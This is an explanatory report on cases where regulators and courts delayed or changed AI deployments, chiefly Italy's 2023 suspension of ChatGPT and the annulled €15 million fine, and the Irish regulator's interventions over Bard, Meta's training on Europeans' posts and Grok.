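# Cases in which regulators delayed or changed an AI deployment

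## What counts as a regulator changing an AI deployment

An AI deployment is the release of an AI system, such as a chatbot, an image generator or a self-driving car, to the people who will use it. Companies usually decide when and where to release a system and what it will do, but since 2023 public authorities have sometimes decided for them. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI. In June 2026, a US export-control order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Both were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, from the US developer Anthropic.

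Most of these authorities had no law written for AI. They used their powers over personal data, competition, road vehicles or exports, and courts used the ordinary rules of litigation. An authority's legal lever is the specific power it uses. It is usually easy to find out which lever an authority used, but harder to establish whether the product changed, whether the authority caused the change, and how long the change lasted.

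### Availability, behaviour and data

An intervention can alter a deployment in three ways:

- An availability change affects who can use a system, where or when. Users in Italy lost ChatGPT in 2023.
- A behaviour change affects what a system will do or refuse to do for those who can use it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, added filters on its models' output after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).
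- A data change affects what personal data a company collects, keeps or trains on. The social network X stopped using its EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

Users notice an availability change at once, and newspapers report it. A data change can go unnoticed outside the company because the chatbot looks and answers as it did before. One intervention can also produce more than one kind of change. Meta's talks with the Irish regulator first delayed its use of people's posts for training, which is a data change, and the output filters came later.

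### The legal terms that recur

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has been in force since 2018. It governs the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything a company does with information about people. Article 58 lets each national data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", subject to review in court. A chatbot cannot run without processing what its users type, so a ban can close the service. *Cease processing orders under the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says such a ban could be worse for a company than a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

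When a company handles personal data across EU borders, the national authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally leads the case. *One Stop Shop (OSS)*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that the company deals with this lead authority for most purposes, and that the lead authority consults the authorities of other affected countries. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it on its own territory.

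An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority makes before it has decided whether the company broke the law. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority other than the lead authority can act urgently on its own territory for up to three months. Hamburg's authority did this in May 2021, when it provisionally banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, according to JD Supra. EU competition law also allows interim measures, but requires urgency, a risk of "serious and irreparable damage to competition" and a finding that there is, at first sight, an infringement, according to the text on EU Monitor.

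Courts can similarly issue a preliminary injunction, which restrains one party until the case is decided. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, that party first gets notice and a hearing. The legal publication Lawfare explains that because the order can last for months or years, the judge first considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win.

These temporary powers matter for AI because investigations can be slow. eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* describes a regulation that will apply from 2 April 2027. Even under its faster procedures, ordinary cross-border investigations are expected to take up to 15 months. An AI company can replace its whole range of models in that time, so an authority that waits for its final decision may rule on a product that nobody uses any more. According to Steptoe's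 *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, the European Commission required Meta on 9 June 2026 to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while its investigation continued.

### Four degrees of causation

A company may change a product for unrelated reasons after a regulator takes an interest in it. Evidence that the regulator caused the change falls into four levels of strength.

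The evidence that a regulator changed a deployment is strongest where an authority or court ordered the change and the company complied, as in Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. An order has a date, a recipient and a legal basis, and anyone can compare its terms with what the company did. Some doubt can remain, because an authority may order something the company was about to do anyway.

A change that a company agreed to during legal proceedings is a slightly weaker case. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the proceedings ended on that basis in September. Companies often make such a promise as an undertaking, a binding commitment to a court or regulator that takes the place of an order. The company has a say in the terms, and usually no judge rules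 on whether it broke the law, but the legal threat and the company's response are both on record.

Other changes follow an informal request. Two months before the Grok case, the same Irish regulator got Meta to agree to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The regulator issued no order, so Meta had nothing to appeal. The Cross-Border Data Forum article credits "intensive engagement" for the agreement, and the pause lasted nearly a year.

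The link between a regulator and a change in deployment is weakest in cases of anticipation, where a company holds back a product because of what it expects a law to require, before any authority has asked it to. Typically, the company launches the product in the United States but not in the EU, and cites a European regulation as the reason.

It is hard to establish that an informal request or anticipation of the law changed a deployment, because the company controls most of the evidence. A firm that postpones a European launch may be worried about the law, but it may also be short of computing capacity, behind on translations, unsure that the product is good enough, or trying to turn its customers against a rule it dislikes. It risks little by blaming regulation, and outsiders cannot see the launch calendar that would show the real reason. An authority can confirm that it made a request,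 but nobody can confirm or deny a company's claim that it acted in anticipation of the law.

Regulators' supporters can make the same mistake in the other direction. The Cross-Border Data Forum article argues that the investigations of 2023 helped push OpenAI and other companies to establish themselves in Europe, appoint data protection officers and publish European privacy policies, and that none of this would have happened voluntarily. That may be true, but when OpenAI set up its Irish company in February 2024, it also gained a lead authority and the prospect of answering mainly to one regulator instead of many. Any company with users across Europe might want that even without an investigation, so we can't use the order of events to separate the two motives.

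Technical trouble is a less likely explanation for a delay if the company released the same product on the same day in countries without the rule. The case that the regulator caused the delay is also stronger if the authority confirms that it asked for the delay, or if the product comes back with changes to the parts the authority objected to. After its pause, for example, Meta resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way for users to object, and steps to strip identifying details from the data. A company that was only using the regulator as an excuse would have had little reason to make those changes.

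### A delay that no authority caused

A delay that a company chooses for itself does not count. Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment, roughly how well its conduct matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage that rules out any safety or security incident as the cause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral".

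The six-week pretraining delay also did not change any deployment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that every current Claude model stayed available and that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to recover part of the lost time. Some press coverage confused the training delay with a release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the model's public release, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also wrote of a paused release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, with no six-week term, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block harmful ones. That pause did affect availability,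 but it was also Anthropic's own choice.

A change counts as anticipating regulation only if the company can name a law, or at least a bill, that its product might breach. Otherwise every cautious decision in a politically exposed industry would be attributed to regulators. Anthropic's measures did come at a time of political pressure. Amodei's essay appeared less than a month after a midterm election in which, by Johnson's account, a backlash against AI played a large part, and the leader of the House Democrats had already promised to make AI regulation a priority. The essay also outlined a federal law and presented the measures as first steps towards following it. But that outline was Amodei's own, so the measures don't count as anticipation.

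Anthropic's delay was not a regulator's doing, and the company had other audiences. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, and Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, shortly after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the announcement the shares closed 15.9% higher, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). None of this makes the delay insincere. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

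### Whether the change lasted

Durability comes down to two questions. Did the legal act survive challenge? And did the change in the product outlast the act?

A regulator can change a deployment even if a court later annuls its penalty. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's authority had imposed on OpenAI, but OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check to ChatGPT within weeks of the 2023 suspension. Counting court victories would miss those changes. In Meta's case there was no formal act for a court to annul, but training resumed on different terms after the pause.

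It also matters why an act is no longer in force. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting the penalty. An annulment on that ground lets the regulator try again, whereas a finding that the company had done nothing wrong would not. Expiry is a different case, because a temporary measure is meant to end.

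A fine counts as a change to a deployment only if it came with an order or if the company changed the product to avoid another fine. Otherwise, users get the same product as before, whatever the size of the fine.

### How the cases were chosen

The cases run from 2023 to December 2026. In each, an authority or court acted against an identifiable AI product, or a company held such a product back and cited the law as its reason. The report includes failed attempts and annulled orders, because listing only successes would exaggerate regulators' power. It also includes powers that no authority had yet used.

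The cases in this report are not a random sample, and it would be difficult to draw one in Europe. The GDPR requires each authority to keep internal records of the measures it takes. Each authority must also publish an annual report, but the report doesn't have to list the types of measures taken or name the companies. The European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, must publish its binding decisions on disputes between them. But if a regulator's email persuades a company to drop a feature before launch, the public may never learn of it.

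Failures are also hard to find because an investigation that comes to nothing often has no announced end. Missing quiet successes makes regulators look weaker than they are, while missing failures makes them look stronger. Nobody knows which gap is larger, so the share of successes among the known cases is weak evidence of how often regulators succeed.

ChatGPT's launch shows how much regulatory activity a list of published decisions can miss. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in 2023. Some of these may have passed to Ireland, or stalled, once OpenAI had an Irish company. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, a representative of another EU country's authority said on a call shortly after the Italian fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published soon. By March 2026, only Italy's authority had published a final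 decision on the launch.

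## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023 OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks because of an order from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority. It reopened the service after changing its privacy notices, its sign-up process and the choices it gave people over their data. The Garante later fined the company €15 million. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

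### A data breach and an urgent order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. It also exposed details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source software library and fixed it the same day. According to Garante Privacy's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI wrote to everyone whose data the bug might have exposed, including 440 people in Italy.

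The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the competent authority. OpenAI reported this one to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March and did not tell the Garante. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary the next day, and later said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would share the report. The Garante answered that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU on 20 March, so it had to notify Italy directly. Three years later, the outcome of the case depended on the same disagreement about which authority OpenAI answered to.

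The Garante learned of the breach from the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March it issued an urgent order, no. 112, whose grounds went well beyond the bug. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four findings:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it collected, what it did with that data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
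- ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false, which made the processing of their data inaccurate.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over.

The Garante emphasized the missing legal basis most, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a news agency report from the day after the order.

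The Garante's president issued the order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which gives regulators the power to limit or ban data processing. An internal rule for urgent cases allowed the president to act alone, and the full panel ratified the order on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply.

OpenAI responded to the order by blocking access from Italy, which was simple to do but did not meet the order's terms. The order covered all processing through ChatGPT of data about people in Italy, many of whom had never used it and appeared in its training data only because someone had written about them online. The block stopped OpenAI from taking in new conversations from Italy, but a user in France could still ask ChatGPT about an Italian. In April 2023, a contributor to the mailing list of Nexa, an internet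 research centre in Turin, asked how anyone could find and block only the data about people in Italy inside such a system, and suspected that full compliance would mean shutting down the whole network.

### Nine conditions and OpenAI's answers

On 3 April OpenAI told the Garante it was willing to meet, and its managers spoke to the Garante's panel by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April it offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the ban. The Garante replied on 11 April with order no. 114 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023), which set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. The suspension of the ban would take effect once OpenAI met those seven, so ChatGPT stayed unavailable in Italy for another two and a half weeks. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) wrongly dates its return to 11 April.

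On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven conditions. The Garante announced ChatGPT's return the same day, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The ban had lasted 29 days from the date of the order.

| Condition and deadline | What OpenAI did | Where it applied | What it changed |
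|---|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how training uses their data (30 April) | Published an explanation in its privacy policy and help centre | Public website | Information |
| Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties (30 April) | Added an online form for objection and erasure, beside an email address | Europe | Use of data |
| Correct false personal data in answers, or erase the data if correction is impossible (30 April) | Took requests by form or email and said it was still researching correction | Europe, for the form | Answers, case by case |
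| Show the privacy notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return (30 April) | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages and showed existing users a pop-up | Required for Italy | Interface |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data (30 April) | Chose "legitimate interest" | Europe, under the GDPR | Legal documents |
| Let users object to training on their own conversations (30 April) | Offered an opt-out form | Users of the consumer service | Use of data |
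| Screen out minors by declared age (30 April) | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a confirmation | Required for Italy | Interface |
| Submit a plan for real age verification (31 May), working by 30 September | Hired the company Yoti to check ages | Italy only | Access for minors |
| Run an agreed information campaign in the main Italian media (15 May) | Gave an interview, bought newspaper space and published a web page | Italy | Public information |

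Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only on one of a fixed set of legal grounds. One is performance of a contract, which covers the processing a service needs in order to work. Another is legitimate interest, which requires the company to weigh its purpose against the interests of the people concerned and gives them a right to object. The Garante let OpenAI choose between legitimate interest and consent. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, so it could keep using people's data unless they objected. Consent would have been far more disruptive because OpenAI would have had to ask them first.

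Several of the changes also applied outside Italy. The Garante had asked for the objection and correction tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI gave European users the form for objecting and requesting erasure. It had good reason to, since authorities elsewhere were opening their own investigations under the same law. The age-verification system from Yoti was only for users in Italy.

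OpenAI also did less than the conditions, as written, required. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, said that new users in Italy would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI's age gate turned away only people who gave an age under 13, and it admitted those between 13 and 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed. The Garante let the service return anyway. Because a declared date of birth is easy to falsify, the authority wanted a stronger age check by September.

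Yoti supplied the stronger age check. OpenAI had first proposed five options to the Garante, including Italy's public digital identity system and a credit card check, and the Garante told it to choose. By November 2023 users could prove their age by taking a selfie, from which software estimated it, by scanning an identity document, or by authorising a temporary card payment of £0.30. OpenAI received only a session number and the result. When it announced the system in September, it reported an average error of 1.79 years for the selfie estimate. With that error, the software can separate adults from young children well but cannot reliably distinguish a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

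The Garante was dissatisfied with OpenAI's information campaign. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, and on 15 May the company bought space in that paper and in *La Stampa*. The order required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante, but it had not done so, and the Garante objected strongly three days later. OpenAI then offered messages on national television and radio, but in June the Garante judged these to be below its expectations. The Garante also refused to let the campaign carry its logo. The dispute over the campaign later became one of the grounds for the fine.

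### Whether the order reached the trained model

Most of OpenAI's changes were to the service around the model rather than the model itself. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid one on GPT-4, and none of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain either. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed that information to learn how language works and to answer questions.

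The order's requirement to correct false statements came closest to affecting the model itself. Garante Privacy reports that OpenAI said it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples. Where correction failed, OpenAI said it kept the person's details out of the answers. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, so a correction made that way would reach users in every country that shared the model. Suppressing a name changes only the behaviour, not the weights. OpenAI's description of the process to the Garante is weak evidence of how many corrections it made or how well they worked.

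If people submitted the objection form, OpenAI could leave their data out of later training, but the models it had already trained were still in use. A person who never used ChatGPT would see most of the benefit with the next model.

OpenAI had started work on its legal documents before the order. Its lawyers began documenting a legal basis on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. On 14 March, before the breach, the company added legitimate interests to its privacy policy. But the policy in force on 30 March was available only in English and contained no information for non-users about training. It is about as clear as it can be that the order caused the later changes to the policy and the sign-up pages. OpenAI made them within a month, while the service was suspended in Italy, following a list and a deadline set by the Garante.

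### What the ban did to work in Italy

The block took effect overnight in only one country, so Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) could compare the change in programmers' output in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days, a method known as difference-in-differences. Their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, uses the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

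The same paper examines daily Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. It compares Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries used to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose sharply. This suggests that output recovered because programmers regained access to ChatGPT, but the search and Tor data cover the whole country and can't show what the programmers in the sample did.

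A later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy produced slightly more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The fall of one half in the first result should therefore not be taken as the effect on Italian programming in general, let alone on the Italian economy. Code on GitHub is also only part of programmers' work.

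Investors may also have reacted to the ban. Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI returned about 9% less during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. The gap is surprisingly large, because the ban was temporary and people could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Fear of further restrictions, or other news that affected the same firms, could explain some of the gap, but the comparison can't separate these causes.

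### The €15 million fine

The Garante continued its inquiry after suspending the ban. On 26 January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR, and on 2 November it adopted decision no. 755. On 20 December it announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet (Garante Privacy, 2024).

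The authority found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data, had given people too little information, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out the campaign ordered in 2023. It assessed only the version of the privacy policy in force on the day of the ban. The fine thus penalized OpenAI for how it had launched ChatGPT and did not require the company to change the product again.

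OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and had not expected a mass consumer service. It held that the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service, and the company then began the paperwork. The Garante answered that training had begun well before the launch and that OpenAI could show no document from that period identifying a legal basis. One assessment dated from February 2023, and another was undated.

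The Cross-Border Data Forum article considers the findings hard to contest but questions the size of the fine. It notes that the fine was almost as large as the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company widely associated with mass biometric surveillance.

OpenAI appealed the decision in court, which automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI obtain a guarantee for the full sum from a bank or insurer, payable on first demand. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May. The Garante removed the decision from its website.

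### Why the Court of Rome annulled it

The court annulled decision 755 on 18 March 2026, and its full reasoning became public on 28 May. OpenAI had raised ten grounds. Tribunale di Roma (2026), in a judgment by a single judge, Damiana Colla, upholds the first, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority when it imposed the fine. The reasoning runs in five steps:

1. Article 56 of the GDPR reserves cross-border cases for the company's lead authority, if it has one.
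2. The GDPR does not expressly say what happens when a company acquires its first EU establishment while a national authority is already pursuing it. The judge therefore relied on an opinion that the European Data Protection Board adopted in July 2019. The opinion is not binding law, but she treated it as an authoritative guide.
3. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority. Only a final decision fixes competence for good.
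4. The Garante lawfully opened its penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment on 15 February, 20 days later. The Garante made its final decision in November.
5. The Garante should therefore have passed the case to Ireland in February, and it had no power to issue the fine.

The date in the fourth step was decisive. OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban, so the ban cannot have prompted the incorporation. But registering a company does not by itself create an establishment under the GDPR, which requires real activity through stable arrangements. The Irish regulator recognised an establishment eleven months after the subsidiary was incorporated.

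The Garante had seen the problem and tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland the material on violations that were still continuing in February 2024 and kept the violations it considered finished, such as the failure to report the breach within 72 hours. It argued that competence over a violation should depend on the rules that applied when the violation occurred, and noted that the Board had described its opinion as "mainly" about continuing violations.

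The judge rejected this. She read "mainly" to mean that the opinion could also cover finished violations, and that continuing ones come up more often only because a company is more likely to move while they are going on. She also objected that the Garante's method would force a court to decide how long a violation had lasted before it could say who could investigate it. She thought the argument about timing missed the point, since the law had stayed the same and only the facts had changed. Other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, which she took as further support.

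A national authority that is not the lead authority may still handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, take urgent provisional measures under Article 66, or step in if the lead authority declines the case. None of these exceptions applied to the fine. The judge ordered each side to pay its own legal costs because the questions were new.

### Who can now judge the launch

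The court left nine of OpenAI's ten grounds undecided. It did not rule on whether training had a legal basis, whether the privacy notices were adequate or whether the €15 million fine was too high. It also did not rule on whether the March 2023 ban was lawful, because OpenAI had challenged only the later decision.

The US law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), which represented OpenAI, presents the outcome as a win for its client in a "landmark" case. That is a fair account of the result, since the fine and the campaign are both gone. But the firm's announcement leaves out the ground of the decision, and a reader could easily take the decision for a finding that OpenAI had complied with the law.

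Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish regulator can take up the alleged violations. ADVANT Nctm expects it to do so in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026). Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because a lead authority's power depends on the company having an establishment on its territory, and OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. They conclude that violations that had ended by February 2024 may now be outside every authority's jurisdiction.

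Christakis and Monga's objection exposes a gap in the judgment. The judge says that the case should have gone to Ireland, but does not explain how Ireland would gain power over conduct that ended before it had any connection with the company. If Christakis and Monga are right, a foreign company could launch across Europe without an office there, wait to see how serious the investigations became, and then escape the pending fines by opening one. The office would have to be a genuine establishment and be recognised before any authority reached a final decision, which would not be hard when investigations take years. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

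The Garante could have raised the issue in an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. PPC Land reported in June 2026 that an appeal was still possible. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the annulment and lists no appeal, and the Garante has not announced one.

### What survived the annulment

The annulment cancelled the fine and the campaign before OpenAI had to pay one or run the other. It did not affect the two 2023 orders, which had produced the changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI also had little reason to reverse those changes, because the GDPR still requires a legal basis, a clear notice and a way to object, whichever authority enforces it.

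ChatGPT still has a setting that lets users keep their conversations out of training. It is less clear whether OpenAI still uses the Yoti check in its 2023 form. Because that check applied only in Italy, it would be the easiest of the measures for OpenAI to replace. The Garante never obtained a campaign that satisfied it.

The Garante can also still impose a temporary ban, though on narrower terms if the company's lead authority is outside Italy. To restrict OpenAI, it would now have to rely on Article 66, which requires urgency and limits measures to three months. That would have been more than enough time in 2023, when 29 days were sufficient. The Garante has continued to use temporary restrictions against other companies. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, on the authority's work in 2025, mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and Clothoff, a service that generates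 fake nude images of real people.

The Garante had restricted another chatbot before ChatGPT. On 2 February 2023, it ordered the US company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. It cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and the lack of any age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Luka had introduced age checks by then, but the Garante found them still deficient. The authority has also fined the developer of Character.AI, another companion chatbot, though Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* puts that fine at only €158,000.

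## The Irish regulator and the delays to Bard, Meta AI and Grok's training

In 2026 the Court of Rome held that Italy's case against OpenAI should have gone to Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC already oversaw Google, Meta and X, which have their EU headquarters in Ireland. In 2023 it delayed the European launch of Bard, Google's chatbot, by about a month. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts, a delay that lasted eleven months, and it took X to court over the training of Grok. None of these interventions ended in a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law.

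### Bard's missing paperwork

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and to most other countries in May, but not to the EU. According to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023), Google told the DPC in May that it planned an EU launch in June, and the DPC sent back detailed questions. Silicon Republic reported that, in the week of the planned launch, deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said the DPC had not had "any detailed briefing nor sight of a data protection impact assessment". Google postponed the launch.

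A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data creates and the safeguards against them. The GDPR requires a company to carry one out before processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It does not normally require the company to get regulatory approval before launching a product, so the DPC could not stop a launch by withholding approval. The DPC could ask questions, and Google knew that it could later restrict the product or fine the company. Google had also just seen Italy suspend ChatGPT.

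Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about four weeks late. By then Google had supplied the missing information. Doyle said Google had also made "a number of changes", in particular giving users more information and changing their controls. Users could, for example, refuse to let Google review their conversations. Doyle did not mention any change to the model behind Bard or to what it would answer. The DPC said its talks with Google would continue after the launch, and Google agreed to review the service and report back after three months. datenschutz notizen's *Google Bard released in the EU after privacy concerns were addressed* therefore overstates the outcome when it describes the DPC as having "cleared" Bard.

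There is good evidence that the DPC caused the delay, although the regulator issued no order. Fortune (2023) also attributes the end of the June plan to the DPC's questions. Some of the extra month may have gone into other work, since Google launched Bard in Brazil on the same day as in the EU and added dozens of languages. But Google itself had given the DPC a June date, which it is unlikely to have done if the product had been far from ready.

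A year later, on 12 September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) returned to the question of the impact assessment. It opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried one out before developing PaLM 2, the model that ran Bard at its European launch, and whether it had done so. None of the four final decisions that the DPC issued in large inquiries in 2025 concerned Google, according to the timeline in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

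### Meta's pause and its missing assistant

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Meta's new privacy policy, due to take effect on 26 June, relied on legitimate interest, the legal basis that OpenAI had chosen in Italy. This meant Meta could use people's posts unless they objected.

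The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the campaigner Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries. According to GRIP, a compliance news service, Meta's policy would have covered material dating back to 2007. People who posted photographs that year could hardly have expected a company to train a language model on them.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) raised its concerns with Meta, and the two met on 13 June, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). Meta announced the pause the next day. The regulator and the company described it differently. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the DPC welcomed a "decision by Meta" that had followed "intensive engagement". Meta said it was "disappointed" by a request from the DPC to delay, according to Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory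 Backlash* (2024). Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was more direct than the DPC, saying in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) that Meta had responded to "our request to pause". Both regulators' statements support Meta's account of why it paused.

Meta also withheld Meta AI, its chatbot assistant, from the European market, saying that without local posts it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience". It called the request a "step backwards for European innovation", according to Silicon Republic. But the DPC's stated concern was the training, and Meta itself decided to withhold the assistant.

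Meta's later conduct weakens its explanation. It launched Meta AI in 41 European countries in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts, and said that it had not trained the model behind the assistant on EU users' data. The European version was limited to text chat in six languages, but Meta could evidently release an assistant in Europe without the posts. It may have been unwilling to do so in 2024 because the product was weaker then, or because withholding it put pressure on the regulators. The DPC's request caused the training pause, but it explains only part of the nine-month delay to the assistant.

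### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

On 4 September 2024, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models. Commissioner Dale Sunderland said the DPC hoped for consistent regulation across Europe and for help with the complaints it had received about several companies (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December.

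The first question is whether a trained model contains personal data. The Board said that storing numbers instead of text does not by itself make a model anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data from the model itself or that users could obtain them through their questions. The developer has to document this, and authorities judge each model separately.

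The Board also said that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training, if the company passes a three-step test:

1. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest.
2. The processing must be necessary, so the company must have no less intrusive way to reach the same goal.
3. The rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. What they could reasonably expect matters here, and so do safeguards such as removing identifying details or letting people object without giving a reason.

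The third question is what happens if a company trained its model unlawfully. Authorities can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the company to erase the data. If those measures are not enough, they can order it to delete the model. But if the finished model is anonymous, the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful.

The opinion gave Meta a way to resume training. noyb wanted companies to ask for consent first, but the Board did not require that. The Board also did not rule on Meta's plan, and left the DPC to apply the test.

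### What Meta changed before it resumed

Meta revised its plan after the opinion and sent it to the DPC, which consulted the other European authorities and made recommendations. Training was to start on 27 May 2025. In the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published six days earlier, the regulator listed what Meta had changed:

- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them more time to act.
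- It made the objection form easier to use, and made it work inside the apps and in every European country.
- It explained how people could keep their posts out of training by making them private.
- It updated its measures for removing identifying details and filtering the training data, and its filters on the model's output.
- It rewrote its legal paperwork, including the impact assessment.

The objection form existed before the pause. In June 2024 the Hamburg commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, was already telling people to object before the 26th. The DPC also counts the form's being open for more than a year as an improvement, which was largely a result of the delay. The extra time was useful because people who objected before May 2025 kept their own posts out of the first round of training. Objections made afterwards could affect only later training.

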